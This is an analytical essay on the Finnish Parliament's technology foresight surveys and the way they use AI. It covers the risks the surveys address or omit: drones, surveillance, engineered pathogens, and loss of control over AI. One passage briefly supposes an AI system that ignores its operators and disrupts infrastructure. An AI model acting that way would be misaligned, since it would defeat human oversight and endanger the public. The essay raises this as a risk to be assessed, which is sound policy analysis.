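| Speech recognition, synthesis and interpreting | 1,581 | Speech recognition and translation (three) |
| Associative memories and neural network processors | 1,455 | None |
| Brokering of commercial platform work | 1,455 | Freely organising remote work (four) |
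| Reading and altering thoughts directly in the brain | 1,445 | Thoughts monitored from the brain (two) |
| Verbots and chatbots | 1,328 | None |

AI led because its technologies scored in many areas. AI that does local work scored in 19 of the 20 areas, almost as many as neural networks, while robot cars scored in 15.

Open data and big data is not among the twelve. Dementia treatment fell furthest among the technologies with known figures. It had four stars in 2013 but finished far outside the top 25 in 2018. Some of this movement reflects the change of formula rather than changes in the world.

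The Committee also ranked the 20 areas of society by how fast technology was changing them. The slides give no unit, so only the order and the rough distances between areas are meaningful.

| Rate of change | Areas |
| --- | --- |
| 5.0 to 6.7 | Passenger transport (6.7), logistics (6.3), work and income (5.9), automation of work (5.8), sustenance (5.3), manufacturing (5.2), built environment (5.0) |
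| 4.0 to 4.6 | Exchange (4.6), acquiring information (4.1), safety and security (4.1), remote impact (4.0) |
| 2.3 to 3.7 | Existential meaning (3.7), power structures (3.1), experiences (2.7), health care (2.6), materials (2.4), energy (2.3), collaboration and trust (2.3) |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | Proficiency and its proof (1.0), redressing disabilities (0.8) |

The Committee for the Future applied these results to economic policy. In an opinion on the plan for public finances in 2019 to 2022, it focused on whether the growth forecasts accounted for the changes in passenger transport, logistics and work anticipated in the survey.

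*Societal Transformations 2018 to 2037* (Linturi and Kuusi, 2018) also raised the possibility of a new Kondratiev cycle, a wave of growth and decline lasting roughly half a century that some economists attribute to major technologies. It mentioned "a potential crisis arising from the rapid transformation of socioeconomic structures" as well. Such a crisis could be severe, and it would come from the speed of adjustment rather than from a dangerous machine or organism, but the summary gives no likelihood or scale for it.

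### A hundred objectives for faster adoption

The 2018 survey came with 100 legislative objectives and 200 new professions, which Linturi and Kuusi arranged under the 20 areas of society. Their summary, however, gives the number of professions as 250. It also describes the objectives more loosely, as "legislative objectives or areas of development in administration", so some may not have required a new law.

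The list of new professions was meant to help Finland prepare people with the right skills. In his April 2018 slides, Linturi listed ways technology affects work, including through production costs, search costs, economies of scale, customers' preferences and regulation. Each of these can create or remove jobs. A count of new professions covers only job creation, so it can't be used to tell whether employment would rise or fall.

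The aim was faster adoption, and Vähämäki and Linturi had already proposed steps towards it in 2016. Vähämäki wrote that if society was to adopt new technology, "norms must be both dissolved and adjusted", and he wanted a list of each technology's regulatory effects in every area of life. Linturi suggested that the state could help a new technology get past established companies by favouring it in public procurement, repealing rules that limited or blocked its use, opening contracts to smaller firms and paying for more training. All four measures would speed adoption, though he also thought the same analysis could help public authorities reduce threats.

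In its own part of the 2018 survey, the Committee acknowledged that the policy recommendations answered the question of what to do "if we want to speed up and ease the transformation". It thought it just as important to ask whether Finland should promote or slow a given change, and whether regulation could affect the consequences. The members called the need for this debate about values one of the survey's main results and promised to continue the debate in further projects.

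The objectives were drawn up to speed adoption, which matters more to a reader looking for safeguards than how many there are. Rules that help a technology into use can also make it safer. Clear liability for accidents, for instance, might reassure both the makers of driverless cars and the people who share the road with them. But a list meant to speed adoption is unlikely to include limits on engineered pathogens or on AI systems that nobody can control, because such limits would slow adoption down. In 2018 the Committee responded to dangers mostly by promising more study.

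The Committee wrote that a transformation "is never to everyone's benefit", and that owners and infrastructure could lose value just as occupations could disappear. It added that renewable energy would not necessarily reduce the world's use of non-renewable energy. These harms are real, but the passage does not separate those that later governments could repair from those they could not. The members also assumed that the technologies would advance globally "regardless of whether we want it or not", though they thought regulation could still change the speed, direction and consequences. Few people would dispute that assumption for a country as small as Finland, but it may help explain why the members wrote about steering technologies and not about international agreements to prevent one.

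### The forecasts in 2026

The 2013 survey can be checked because it set a date. All 100 technologies were supposed to be available by 2020 at the latest, so that their effects could be vast by 2030.

Self-driving cars arrived just within the forecast's deadline. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, and has since expanded to other US cities. People still drive nearly all the world's cars, so the forecast was right about the technology but looks too early about its effect.

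Solar energy was a clear success. Linturi predicted in 2016 that prices would keep falling, and by 2024 panels cost less than a quarter of what they had in 2013 and the world had more than ten times as much solar capacity. Complete DNA sequencing and automatic translation were also in routine use by 2020.

Drugs to prevent dementia did not arrive. Lecanemab, which American regulators approved in 2023, modestly slows the early stages of Alzheimer's disease but does not prevent it. Linturi and Kuusi had evidently lowered their expectations by 2018, when they rated the maturity of dementia treatment and prevention at only 3 out of 7.

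Linturi was too hopeful about augmented reality glasses. In 2016 he described them as "on the threshold of a very broad market breakthrough", but Microsoft stopped making its HoloLens headset in 2024, and the glasses are still far less common than smartphones.

The 2013 ranking of vactrains, which run through tubes with most of the air pumped out, was more accurate than the later enthusiasm. Linturi and colleagues had given them a single star. In 2016 Linturi gave them four pluses for progress, citing a test track in California and an estimated speed of 1,200 km/h. News about prototypes had looked like progress towards a product, but Hyperloop One, one of the best-known developers, carried two passengers at 172 km/h in 2020 and closed in 2023.

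The surveys were right about the direction of AI but slow to reflect how important chatbots would become. Chatbots had no entry in 2013, became a proposed category in 2016 and ranked twelfth for genericity in 2018. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, hundreds of millions of people began to use such programs for writing, study and work. Neural networks, the technology behind these chatbots, already ranked first in 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release.

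The ranking of the areas has held up less well. The 2018 survey ranked passenger transport first, logistics second, acquiring information ninth and energy seventeenth. So far, AI has changed how people find and produce information far more than driverless vehicles have changed how they travel. The world's solar capacity also roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2024. The survey looks ahead to 2037, so transport may still catch up.

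These forecasts concern whether a technology would work and spread, so getting them right is no evidence that the forecasters would also foresee what could go badly wrong.

### Weapons, surveillance and machines beyond control

The 2013 survey had little room to discuss threats. Vähämäki's preface lists six topics for each of the 20 areas, from the current situation and its costs to the potential threats of new technology. The descriptions of the areas fill about 33 pages in total, so if each topic had received equal space, threats would have had roughly a quarter of a page per area.

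The fullest discussion of values came after the 2018 survey, in one of the follow-up projects that the Committee had promised. In *Tulevaisuuden sosioteknisiä vastakkainasetteluja* (2019), Toni Ahlqvist, a professor who had co-written the 2013 survey, examined the social conflicts around the leading technologies. He assumed that every trend provokes a counter-trend and that the tension between them produces something new. He organised the conflicts into ten fields, such as the data economy, control by algorithms, and the political system. The Committee's foreword turned them into 24 questions that a reader can ask about any technology. The foreword's examples are more concrete than anything in the prefaces to the surveys.

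The 2013 survey covered defence and counter-terrorism in about one page. Laser weapons shared a one-star entry with wireless power transfer, and none of the 100 titles mentioned autonomous weapons. In its 2019 foreword, the Committee discussed Ahlqvist's example of operators in an office on another continent who use drones to kill suspected terrorists. It observed that such drones make killing an easier solution than negotiation, and that the target cannot strike back at the attackers. It also warned that small drones are so cheap and simple that almost anyone could use them to disrupt air traffic or drop dangerous objects or substances on a crowd.

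This warning was specific about the harm and its victims, and it was accurate but late. Islamic State had been dropping grenades from small commercial drones in Iraq by 2017, and reported drone sightings closed London's Gatwick airport in December 2018. Both sides in Ukraine have since used cheap drones on a huge scale. In 2016, when quadcopters were among the fastest risers, Linturi's summary had mentioned only that they were "already performing many tasks" and that countries were adjusting their laws. The military drones in the Committee's 2019 example also had human operators, so the example does not cover the further problem of weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, with no person deciding on each killing.

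Technologies that could be used for surveillance were prominent in all three surveys, usually as useful products. Human recognition systems had three stars in 2013. Linturi gave them four pluses in 2016 and called recognising people from an image made from their DNA "a significant breakthrough". By 2018, recognising faces and emotions ranked seventh for genericity and reading thoughts ranked eleventh. In 2019, however, the Committee asked who has access to the information a technology produces and whether the technology concentrates control of that information. Its example was the voice assistant in a phone or home speaker, which gives users information while collecting information about them in a company's database. The members left open how far this might go and did not discuss a state using the same tools to make opposition impossible, which could be very hard to undo.

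Biology appears in the surveys mainly as a source of medicines and materials. The 2013 list gave three stars each to drugs based on genetically modified organisms, organisms that produce useful materials, and artificial cells. The 2016 review spent about 12 pages on biotechnology and pharmacology, twice as many as on AI. Linturi's summary of the fastest risers reported frequent breakthroughs in genetics-based medicines but did not mention misuse or accidents. In 2019, one of the Committee's questions was whether a technology extends people's ability to create new kinds of life. This question is relevant to those risks, but it doesn't separate harmful technologies from useful ones, because the answer could be yes for both an engineered pathogen and a vaccine.

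Linturi's 2016 proposal to monitor general AI would have been a natural place to raise the danger that people could lose control of machines. In his summary of the new categories, he wrote one sentence on the subject, that artificial intelligence "is progressing towards more and more important applications". In 2019 the Committee asked whether technology narrows the ways people solve problems, distances them from public life or changes their self-determination. None of its 24 questions was about whether anyone could correct or switch off a system that acted against its users' wishes. Researchers had been discussing that problem in public for years, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about it, *Superintelligence*, had been a bestseller in 2014.

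The Committee came closest to addressing a large political danger when it considered concentrated power. The 2013 survey gave democracy, freedom and social cohesion at most two pages. In the 2018 survey, power structures were one of the 20 areas, and neural networks scored highest in it. The 2019 foreword described three competing paths for digitalisation, led by the state in China, by companies in the United States and by human needs in the European Union. The members wrote that different choices of values would produce very different societies. They asked whether a technology concentrates resources and whether it could change the way democracy works. These are good questions, but the members did not estimate how likely a lasting loss of democracy was, or propose a limit on anyone's control of the technology.

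The optimistic titles therefore reflect the purpose of the surveys fairly well, but only part of what the Committee thought. The Finnish edition of 2018 was still called "A hundred new opportunities for Finland", and Vähämäki introduced the English one as Linturi and Kuusi's "perhaps the most important book ever written about radical technologies". The members who approved this enthusiasm also told readers that some people would lose, and they had a professor examine the conflicts. Two of their 24 questions fit extreme and irreversible harm quite well: how a technology could weaken nature's ability to recover, and what its worst risks are. When the Committee worked through drones, creative work and voice assistants as examples, it applied 15 of the questions, but neither of these two.

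## The AI-assisted surveys of 2025 and 2026

The early surveys relied on volunteers to collect news and a few people to assign scores. In 2024 the Committee launched a pilot on a single technology, humanoid robots, to test whether generative AI could do some of this work. By 2026 the same team had used AI for most steps of a new survey of 100 technologies.

AI can work through thousands of combinations of technology and human need that two people would never have time to consider at length, so lack of time is no longer an excuse for leaving dangers out. It also produces far more text than anyone, including the Committee's members, is likely to check.

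### How the pilot worked

*Humanoid robots from now to 2040's* (Björkroth, Jussila and colleagues, 2025) examined what humanoid robots might do in each of the RTI's 20 areas of need. It defined them as two-legged machines that can use tools made for people, take spoken instructions and carry out tasks without being programmed separately for each one. The five authors, who included Linturi and Höyssä, began writing in autumn 2024 and were still updating the text in March 2025, just before they handed it over.

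According to EPTA's *AI-assisted technology foresight*, the team chose humanoid robots because several companies had shown capable machines and investors in the United States and China were spending heavily on them. A robot that learned a skill might also upload it to every other robot in its network, so new abilities could spread around the world quickly.

The team used ChatGPT o1, a model from the American company OpenAI that works through a problem in steps before it answers. They combined it with *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the program looks up relevant passages in a set of documents and uses them to write its answer. To prepare those documents, a human analyst searched the web for the state of the technology, which led to profiles of eleven robot makers, and revised the 2018 descriptions of the 20 areas.

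AI had a part in three stages:

1. refining the descriptions of the 20 areas so that a model could use them
2. identifying possible effects of the robots over several rounds
3. assessing those effects systematically, using rules of thumb

The second stage had always taken the most work. Björkroth and colleagues found that open questions produced the most probable answers, which were already widely known. A language model learns from existing text, so it tends to answer a general question about the future of robots with what people have written most often. They therefore made the model look for links between the robots and each area's particular goals and values. In logistics, for instance, this would mean asking how a robot with hands might affect the accuracy or cost of moving goods.

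They concluded that the answers were only as good as the questions, and that the results would have been more random without the RTI's framework. They also reported that, with careful guidance, the AI identified effects more comprehensively than experts had in earlier surveys.

This finding is plausible, but the comparison favours the AI. The 20 chapters on effects fill about 142 pages, or about seven pages for each combination of robots and an area. In 2018 Linturi and Kuusi wrote only a short statement for each combination because they had 2,000 to cover. The summary also doesn't count the effects that experts and AI found, and a longer list isn't necessarily more accurate. In a fairer test, experts would have listed the effects on a few areas without seeing the AI's answers, and other people would have judged both lists without knowing who or what had written them.

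The main check was the analyst's judgment. EPTA says the team developed prompts that returned results "credible and acceptable" to an analyst who knew the source material. The team kept the intermediate and final prompts and the answers so that others could inspect them. Vähämäki, who chaired the Committee's steering group on technology foresight, stressed in his foreword that experts had decided what was essential and that AI had not written the report for them.

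Such a check should catch answers based on a misreading of the source material. It is less suitable for extreme risk, because a competent analyst may at first find an unfamiliar catastrophe implausible. An analyst who changes the prompts until the answers look acceptable could remove surprising answers along with foolish ones. A later reader could look for this in the record of prompts, provided it includes the rejected answers and the reasons for rejecting them.

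### Robots outside the factory

The AI produced short descriptions of possible effects, and the summary quotes some of them. The quoted effects for manufacturing include better product quality, customised goods, local economic growth, mass unemployment among less-skilled workers and the production of illegal goods. Those for "remote impact", or acting at a distance, include robots standing in for absent people and helping isolated regions take part in society, as well as criminals using robots anonymously and terrorists gaining new capabilities.

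The authors saw a common danger of polarisation between people who have access to the robots' benefits and people who don't. They also thought robots would strengthen several challenger regimes, including remote services, the sharing economy and decentralised production.

They expected the effects on society to become apparent over the next 5 to 20 years. The Committee for the Future's *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (2026) replied to the first part of the government's Report on the Future and cited a more specific forecast from the pilot. Robots that converse with people and learn by themselves would begin to spread beyond manufacturing within 5 to 10 years and go on to transform society fundamentally.

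The two periods are compatible, since robots could start to spread around 2030 and have their largest effects much later. A few thousand robots in warehouses and homes would be enough to show that the spread had begun. In October 2025 the robot maker 1X, one of the eleven in the pilot, was already taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, although a remote human operator could take over chores it had not yet learned. But a fundamental transformation would require machines that work reliably without such help, at a price that many households, hospitals and small firms could afford.

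Björkroth and colleagues acknowledged other influences on the speed of change, including regulation, taxes, the cost of retraining staff, and the discomfort many people feel around machines that look almost human. They noted that the internet was technically mature long before most of the world used it. Yet they also described progress in the whole field as "unstoppable". This seems to conflict with their view that society still had time to guide development in the direction it wanted, unless they meant that governments could influence how people use the robots but not whether companies build them.

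### Which dangers the pilot covered

The pilot covered harm more than the earlier surveys did. The legislative objectives in the 2018 survey were meant mainly to speed adoption, while the policy points in the pilot concentrated on preventing harm. According to the pilot, this is because policy typically works by reducing negative effects, although many of the benefits would need policy too.

The authors warned of misuse for theft, fraud, surveillance, and combat, and of large-scale cyberattacks on networks of robots. Such cyberattacks could be especially serious if the robots share what they learn, since the channel that distributes a useful skill might also distribute a fault or a hostile instruction. The authors proposed broader cybersecurity measures for both digital and physical threats, and suggested that policymakers consider regulating technology transfers and preventing the militarisation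 of civilian robots. They did not estimate how many people a cyberattack might harm, or compare its likelihood with that of ordinary crime.

They also came closer to the problem of losing control than the Committee had in its 24 questions of 2019. They asked what Europe would do if robots made decisions according to values that were not transparent or that users could not change. Their example was a robot deciding what to prioritize in an unforeseen situation. This good question applies beyond Europe. They treated it mainly as a possible clash between European values and technology from elsewhere, but researchers who worry about loss of control also fear that a system may pursue aims its own developers never intended, which could happen with a European robot too.

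On concentrated power, the AI suggested that ownership and control of robots might create new social classes. The authors added that some companies could become "gatekeepers" of production and that businesses could become locked in to one supplier. They compared early choices in the robot market to Finland's purchase of F-35 fighter jets, which commits the country to a path that is hard to leave, and thought such choices could shape development for decades. The RTI's scoring leaves out this kind of path dependence. Decades of dependence on a supplier are still different from a permanent loss of democratic control, however, and the authors did not discuss how the first might lead to the second.

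The recommendations were weaker than the warnings. Many were things policymakers "may need to" consider, with no responsible ministry or deadline named. One of the more concrete recommendations was that essential services should keep working if robots fail. A government could test this by switching off the robots in a hospital ward for a day and checking whether the staff could still care for the patients.

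The summary lists robot-based terrorism a few lines from a new insurance market, calls both "anticipated impacts", and assigns no points or likelihoods to either. AI helped the authors find more dangers, but readers still had to work out which ones deserved attention first.

### From one technology to a hundred

In his foreword of May 2025, Vähämäki already proposed an AI-based update of the whole list during 2026. He wrote that it would keep the information fresh, bring weak signals to notice in time and make assessments comparable across sectors. A person had done the searching in the pilot, but while it was under way AI became more useful for collecting evidence. EPTA reports that "deep research" modes, in which a program searches the web, reads many pages and writes up what it has found, made it possible to scan for new technologies according to the RTI's principles.

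In the 2026 survey, Björkroth and colleagues wanted to update the picture of the technologies most likely to change society by 2045 and to find out how far AI could support a complete RTI process under "explicit analytical constraints". These included fixed descriptions of the technologies and the 20 areas, and written scoring criteria. AI worked within these constraints in most steps.

The team sorted the 100 technologies into twelve groups. They described each one as a bundle of solutions that could remove a technical, economic, institutional or operational bottleneck in several areas at once. A cheap and durable battery, for example, could remove the same obstacle for cars, delivery robots and medical devices.

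A summary of about 90 pages presents the results first by area of society and then by group of technologies, followed by a chapter on method and the conclusions. Most of the research material is in more than 2,000 pages of appendices, which the authors designed mainly for AI systems to read. The six attachments also show what an outsider would need to check the work.

| Attachment | Content | What a checker could do with it |
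| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A table of the effects of 100 technologies on 20 areas | Look for scores that seem out of line |
| 2 | An entry for each technology, with sources, maturity and expected fields of impact | Open the sources and compare them with the claims |
| 3 | The expected effects, arranged by area from passenger transport to power structures | Compare what different technologies would do to the same need |
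| 4 | The descriptions used in gathering evidence on the technologies | See what the search included and left out |
| 5 | The descriptions of the areas used in anticipating effects | See which goals and values guided the answers |
| 6 | The criteria for maturity and effect | Score an entry again and compare the results |

This is a more complete record than a reader could get from two experts' memories of why they gave a technology 10 points instead of 5. Someone could also easily repeat the scoring by giving the same descriptions and criteria to several models, or to one model several times, to see how much the scores varied. This was not possible with the 2018 survey, because Linturi and Kuusi could not forget their first answers before scoring all 2,000 pairs again.

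The 2026 survey covers more technologies than the pilot, but in less depth. The pilot had seven pages for each combination of technology and area. At that length, 100 technologies and 20 areas would have filled about 14,000 pages. The 2026 appendices have roughly one page per combination, including the technology entries, tables and background descriptions. Although the survey is very long, its coverage of any one effect, such as how cooperating AI agents might affect power structures, is fairly brief.

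### The three technologies at the top

The members of the Committee for the Future reported the leading results shortly before the survey came out in May 2026. They named three technologies as likely to change the creation of value most over 20 years:

- worldwide broadband
- cooperating multi-agent AI
- reliable AI systems

The members wrote that all three would take AI deeper into the workings of society. Broadband would do this because people and machines in remote places need a connection to use AI that runs in data centres. In multi-agent AI, several programs divide a task. One might plan a delivery route while another negotiates the price and a third deals with the customer.

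In 2018 the leading technology was the broad family of neural networks and deep learning. The two AI entries in the new top three concern how AI systems work together and whether people can depend on them. This suggests that the authors now largely take capable AI for granted and are looking for what still limits its use. But the two lists have different categories, and the 2026 list also uses a new assessment method, so a change in rank is poor evidence of a change in the world.

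In a survey organised around bottlenecks, reliable AI matters mostly because unreliability holds back adoption. A hospital will not let a program adjust medication if it makes a dangerous mistake in one case in a hundred. If the rate fell to one in a million, hospitals might use it everywhere, and similar improvements could allow wider use of AI in transport, banking and public administration. A technology with effects in so many areas would rank high in the RTI even if nobody had considered whether it could prevent a disaster. The entry could therefore easily mislead a reader looking for signs of concern about safety. The Finnish word *luotettava* means both "reliable" and "trustworthy", and the European Union uses it for AI that respects people's rights as well as for AI that works.

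Greater reliability would make accidents rarer, but it would not prevent misuse, because a dependable system is more useful to a criminal or an authoritarian government too. More services would depend on these systems as they improved, so a rare failure could affect many more people. A high rank for reliable AI is good news for safety only if "reliable" also covers who can give the system orders and whether anyone can stop it.

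The members found the ranking consistent with what experts had told them about AI in hearings on the Report on the Future. This agreement is some evidence that the AI's list was not eccentric, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be, because experts and AI models rely on much of the same published material. A ranking with AI near the top was also the conventional answer in 2026, the kind Björkroth and colleagues had warned about a year earlier.

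### Loss of control and lasting power in a survey of value

For each technology, Björkroth and colleagues list sources, assess maturity and identify the expected fields of impact. For each area, they describe how technology may change the way people create, organise and contest value. Their published outline has no separate headings for the gravest plausible harm, misuse or reversibility. Individual entries can still discuss these dangers, and with 2,000 combinations, some probably do. But without standard headings, dangers are harder to compare across technologies, and readers have to know about a danger before they can search for it.

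A warning about concentrated power belongs most obviously in the area called power structures. Suppose a small group used AI to monitor every opponent and made itself impossible to remove. This would strengthen the dominant regime of opaque power and do nothing for the regime challenging it. On a strict reading of the 2018 scale, the technology would therefore score at most 5 points in that area, fewer than a useful tool for online citizens' panels.

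The 2026 survey still pairs dominant regimes with challenger regimes. It therefore has the same problem, unless its scorers consider the entrenchment of an old regime as important as the rise of a new one.

Loss of human control raises a different difficulty because it has no area of its own. An AI system that ignored its operators could disrupt energy, transport and health care, and in the worst case could threaten people's survival. If the assessments divide this harm among 20 areas, each entry may describe only a local disturbance, such as late deliveries or cancelled operations, and somebody would have to combine the entries to recognise a catastrophe. The groups of technologies are meant to help readers see broader patterns, and a reader could ask an AI system to combine the entries. It would be safer to include the combined danger in the survey itself, where others could criticise it.

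### Asking the survey questions

Few people will read all 2,000 pages from beginning to end, so the appendices have a standard structure that helps an AI system find related material. They were also published as a data package with instructions. As an example, Linturi built and shared RTI-GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that uses the survey's data to answer questions. A member of Parliament could ask, for instance, which technologies might change elder care by 2035 and get an answer in a minute.

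RTI-GPT could make the survey much more useful to the Committee. A printed report presents its material in a fixed order, while RTI-GPT can gather everything on one ministry's field or explain an entry in simpler terms. Readers could also use it to look for dangers, for example by asking it to find every mention of irreversible harm or to name the technologies that would be most useful to a government that wanted to stay in power permanently.

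Björkroth and colleagues warn that the quality of the answers differs between models even when the database and the instructions are identical. When the survey came out, a free ChatGPT account gave access only to the basic thinking mode. They considered this enough for exploring the content, but said that the extended mode could produce deeper insights. Two MPs could therefore get different answers to the same question about the survey because one of them had a paid account.

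RTI-GPT also adds another stage at which errors can enter. AI helped to collect the evidence and anticipate the effects, and with RTI-GPT it also selects and summarises the results. An answer may omit an important condition that was in the appendix. For example, the tool might shorten "could weaken elections if one company controls the service" to "could weaken elections", leaving out the company's control, which Parliament could do something about. If a claim might influence a decision, it makes sense to ask where in the attachments it comes from and then read the original.

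Anyone can use the data package to build a similar tool with another company's model. This protects the survey if OpenAI changes its terms and lets readers compare answers. EPTA offers the example so that users can test whether this way of reading the results is useful at all.

### Invented sources and 2,000 pages to check

In spring 2026 experts warned the Committee for the Future that language models may cite sources inaccurately or make things up convincingly enough for the falsehoods to spread. They also warned that AI systems may produce research faster than people can verify it, which could make it harder to judge what is reliable. The same risks apply to the committee's own survey, which was written largely with AI, although the experts were describing threats to the information environment in general.

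The source references in Attachment 2 are the main defence against invented evidence. A checker can use them to check whether a source exists and then whether it supports the claim. The second step matters more, because a real article about a laboratory prototype may be cited as evidence that a product is on sale. On the 2018 scale, this mistake could raise a technology's maturity from 3 to 6 and double its total score. An error in a single effect can add at most 140 points, which is 20 points times the highest maturity. A checker with limited time can therefore best protect the ranking by starting with the 100 maturity scores.

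Checking all the effects would take much longer. At ten minutes for each of the 2,000 combinations, one person would need about 333 hours, or nearly nine working weeks. That is a lot for a committee with a staff of four, though possible for a commissioned project.

Checking a random sample takes less work and can measure general quality, but it is a poor way to find rare and important mistakes. If 5% of the 2,000 effects contained a serious error, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If just two entries contained a bad misjudgement of a catastrophic danger, the same sample would have only about a 6% chance of including either. Specialists need to read the entries on engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and advanced AI in full, however good the rest of the survey appears to be.

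The checkers also need enough knowledge to notice an error. An expert on young people's employment told the Committee that checking the quality of AI-produced content often takes experience. The expert was talking about new graduates, but the point also applies to MPs judging an entry on gene synthesis.

To avoid conventional answers, the pilot forced the model to consider particular goals and scenarios. This works only for the perspectives that somebody thinks to include. The pilot's lists contain crime and terrorism, so its prompts evidently did not confine the model to benefits. To find extreme risks, a team could tell the model to assume that a country has permanently lost its food supply or its democracy, and then work backwards to the technologies that might have contributed. This would prevent the model from answering only with familiar points about jobs and productivity, but many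 of the answers would be far-fetched, and people would have to sort them.

### Should a parliament use AI for foresight?

The Committee has good practical reasons to try AI-assisted surveys. Eight years passed between the full surveys of 2018 and 2026, and its members wrote in 2026 that AI's abilities were changing from month to month. According to the pilot study, the labour involved was the RTI's most significant challenge. Several ministries similarly told the Committee that collecting and combining information left their staff less time for analysis. The Committee's account of these statements includes the hope that AI could support a constantly updated picture of the world, alternative scenarios and deeper policy assessments.

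The members also invited an expert statement from outside, *Artificial Intelligence in Foresight* (Suominen, 2025), which they received on 26 February 2025, shortly before the team delivered the pilot. The invitation shows that the Committee treated the use of AI as a matter for discussion and didn't leave it entirely to its contractors.

Using AI may mean that fewer people take part. Vähämäki wrote that AI had cut the time needed to a fraction of what experts would have spent reading the sources and organising joint brainstorming. Those sessions were also useful in themselves, because an official who has argued about a technology in a workshop is more likely to remember it when drafting a law. But the old process was not very representative, since it relied on links from a mostly male group of Finns. An AI search may find evidence that this group would have missed, although it will still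 favour material published online, especially in English.

The choice of model also needs more care when the subject is AI itself. OpenAI, whose program helped to assess humanoid robots, had invested in two of the eleven companies in the pilot, Figure and 1X. There is no evidence that this affected the answers. But a parliament would ask a human consultant about such interests, and it can guard against their influence by running important questions through models from several developers and publishing the differences between the answers.

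The members included the AI-assisted survey's three leading technologies in their reply to the Report on the Future, so the ranking became part of the reasoning they submitted to the full Parliament. The survey was not yet public, and outsiders could not examine its sources. This does little harm when the claim is that AI will go deeper into society, which is uncontroversial. A claim that some danger was negligible would need much more scrutiny before members submitted it to Parliament in the same way.

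Specialists could do some of that scrutiny in the time that AI saves. In a future survey, the model could draft one extra entry for each technology, describing the worst plausible harm and explaining why later governments might or might not be able to undo it. Checking the 100 entries at an hour each would take less than three working weeks in total.

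## Studies of genetic engineering, the pandemic and technological threats

In 2020 the Committee had Risto Linturi apply the RTI to three narrower subjects: genetic engineering, the COVID-19 pandemic and the UN Sustainable Development Goals. Each gave him more reason to discuss danger than a list of 100 promising technologies had. Genetic engineering can produce pathogens, the pandemic was already a disaster, and the English subtitle of the sustainable development study includes the word "threats". He named more kinds of serious harm than the general surveys had, but wrote very little about how likely or how large they were.

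### Genetic engineering: two years of news

The genetics study began with a European Commission request to member states for information on new genomic techniques. EU governments wanted a report on these techniques by the end of April 2021. Finland's Board for Gene Technology asked the Committee whether it had looked at the subject since its 2018 survey. Linturi's Finnish text, *Geeniteknologian kehitys 2018-2020 eri merkitysaloilla* (2020), is dated 9 March 2020, two days before the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic. The Committee published it in English that autumn with its own preface.

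For the English edition, *Development of genetic engineering in different areas of application 2018–2020* (2020), Linturi drew on links collected since 2018 by the survey's Facebook group, which had grown to more than 3,000 members. He sorted the news into six technologies, from reading DNA to building synthetic cells, and four uses: food, materials, health and the environment. For each he described the background, recent events and what he expected next. He gave no scores, so there were no totals that could hide a bad entry.

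Most of the news was good. Researchers had bred rice that grows in salt water, and a prototype blood test that cost €200 to produce could identify 13 cancers. Linturi thought science might find ways in the 2020s or 2030s to lengthen healthy life by 20–30%.

### Anthrax, pollen and edited children

In a short warning about engineered disease, he argued that writing DNA was becoming so cheap that nobody would be able to control it, and that companies already sold sequences to order. He gave the example of students who ordered pieces of anthrax from several services and combined them into "functional Anthrax". The members repeated the story in their preface to illustrate the risks.

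The story is hard to believe as told. The anthrax bacterium has more than five million letters of DNA. Linturi himself lists the replacement of the whole *E. coli* genome, which is smaller, among the recent advances, and that took a specialist laboratory years. The students may have assembled a few genes. The members' worry was sound, but they endorsed weak evidence for it when a better example was available. In 2018 Canadian researchers published their reconstruction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they had bought by mail order.

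Neither they nor Linturi estimated how many people an engineered pathogen might kill, or how likely an attack was. Bioterrorism appears in a list of growing environmental risks, along with climate change and chemical pollution. Linturi judged the likelihood of only a few risks, and he saw zero chance that synthetic DNA with six or eight letters, instead of nature's four, would spread among living things.

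Linturi's other main example was pollen that researchers had learned to load with a gene editor, which changes the DNA of the seeds when the pollen fertilises a plant. He thought this would make it possible to alter wild plants over long distances. He saw no practical way to prevent that, so he wanted society to learn to detect it and respond. He didn't discuss whether anyone could restore a wild population afterwards, which determines whether the harm is irreversible.

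Gene drives raise the same problem in a stronger form, but the study never mentions them. An ordinary gene passes to about half of an organism's offspring. A gene drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it, and a small release can spread through a whole wild population. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London used one to wipe out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes. The experiment fell within the study's two-year period, but Linturi's mosquito story was about a modified fungus that kills the insects. A gene drive might save many people from malaria but might also be very hard to reverse if it went wrong, so it would have been an ideal case for weighing a large benefit against the risk of permanent damage.

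Linturi reported that the birth of the first gene-edited babies, in China, had shocked scientists and the public. He did not mention that their descendants could inherit the edits, or say whether the law should forbid such experiments. He forecast that gene-editing tools might one day spread through adults' bloodstreams to change their DNA, and that amateurs might take up gene editing for recreation.

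In their preface, the members went a little further and took up the two questions they had not used in 2019, about a technology's worst risks and about nature's ability to recover. On the worst risks, they referred to their earlier examples, which included the anthrax and the pollen. On nature, they said that indoor farming could free fields for wildlife, then asked whether the rules for modified organisms should be looser in closed buildings than outdoors. This distinction is the closest the preface comes to discussing irreversible harm, because a grower can destroy a crop in a sealed room but can't recover pollen that has spread outdoors.

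### Wide use as a defence against misuse

Linturi concluded that criminal use of genetic engineering could not be controlled. In his view, the "only efficient method" of protection was to use the technology so widely for good purposes that society would have the skills to respond. He therefore recommended more training and research money, better access to genetic data, and lighter restrictions, especially on plant breeding and food.

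This argument has some merit, because a country needs laboratories and trained people to identify a new pathogen and develop a vaccine, and it won't have them if it drives the whole field abroad. COVID-19 soon supported the point, when scientists sequenced the virus's genome within weeks and used it to design vaccines.

But the same study describes another defence. Linturi wrote that if most people buy DNA from companies instead of making it at home, it will be possible to restrict the synthesis of sequences from known infectious diseases. Many large suppliers had been screening orders voluntarily since 2009. He did not recommend such controls and expected cheap home machines to defeat them eventually, but even a ten-year delay would be worthwhile. The need for experts also does not justify lighter rules on crops, because a government can train virologists and still regulate maize strictly.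 Nearly all his recommendations would have made equal sense without the threat of bioterrorism.

The members called this argument Linturi's "core message" and neither endorsed nor disputed it. They themselves proposed a permanent European institution to follow new technology, with no particular duty to look for biological threats.

### What COVID-19 taught, and for which pandemics

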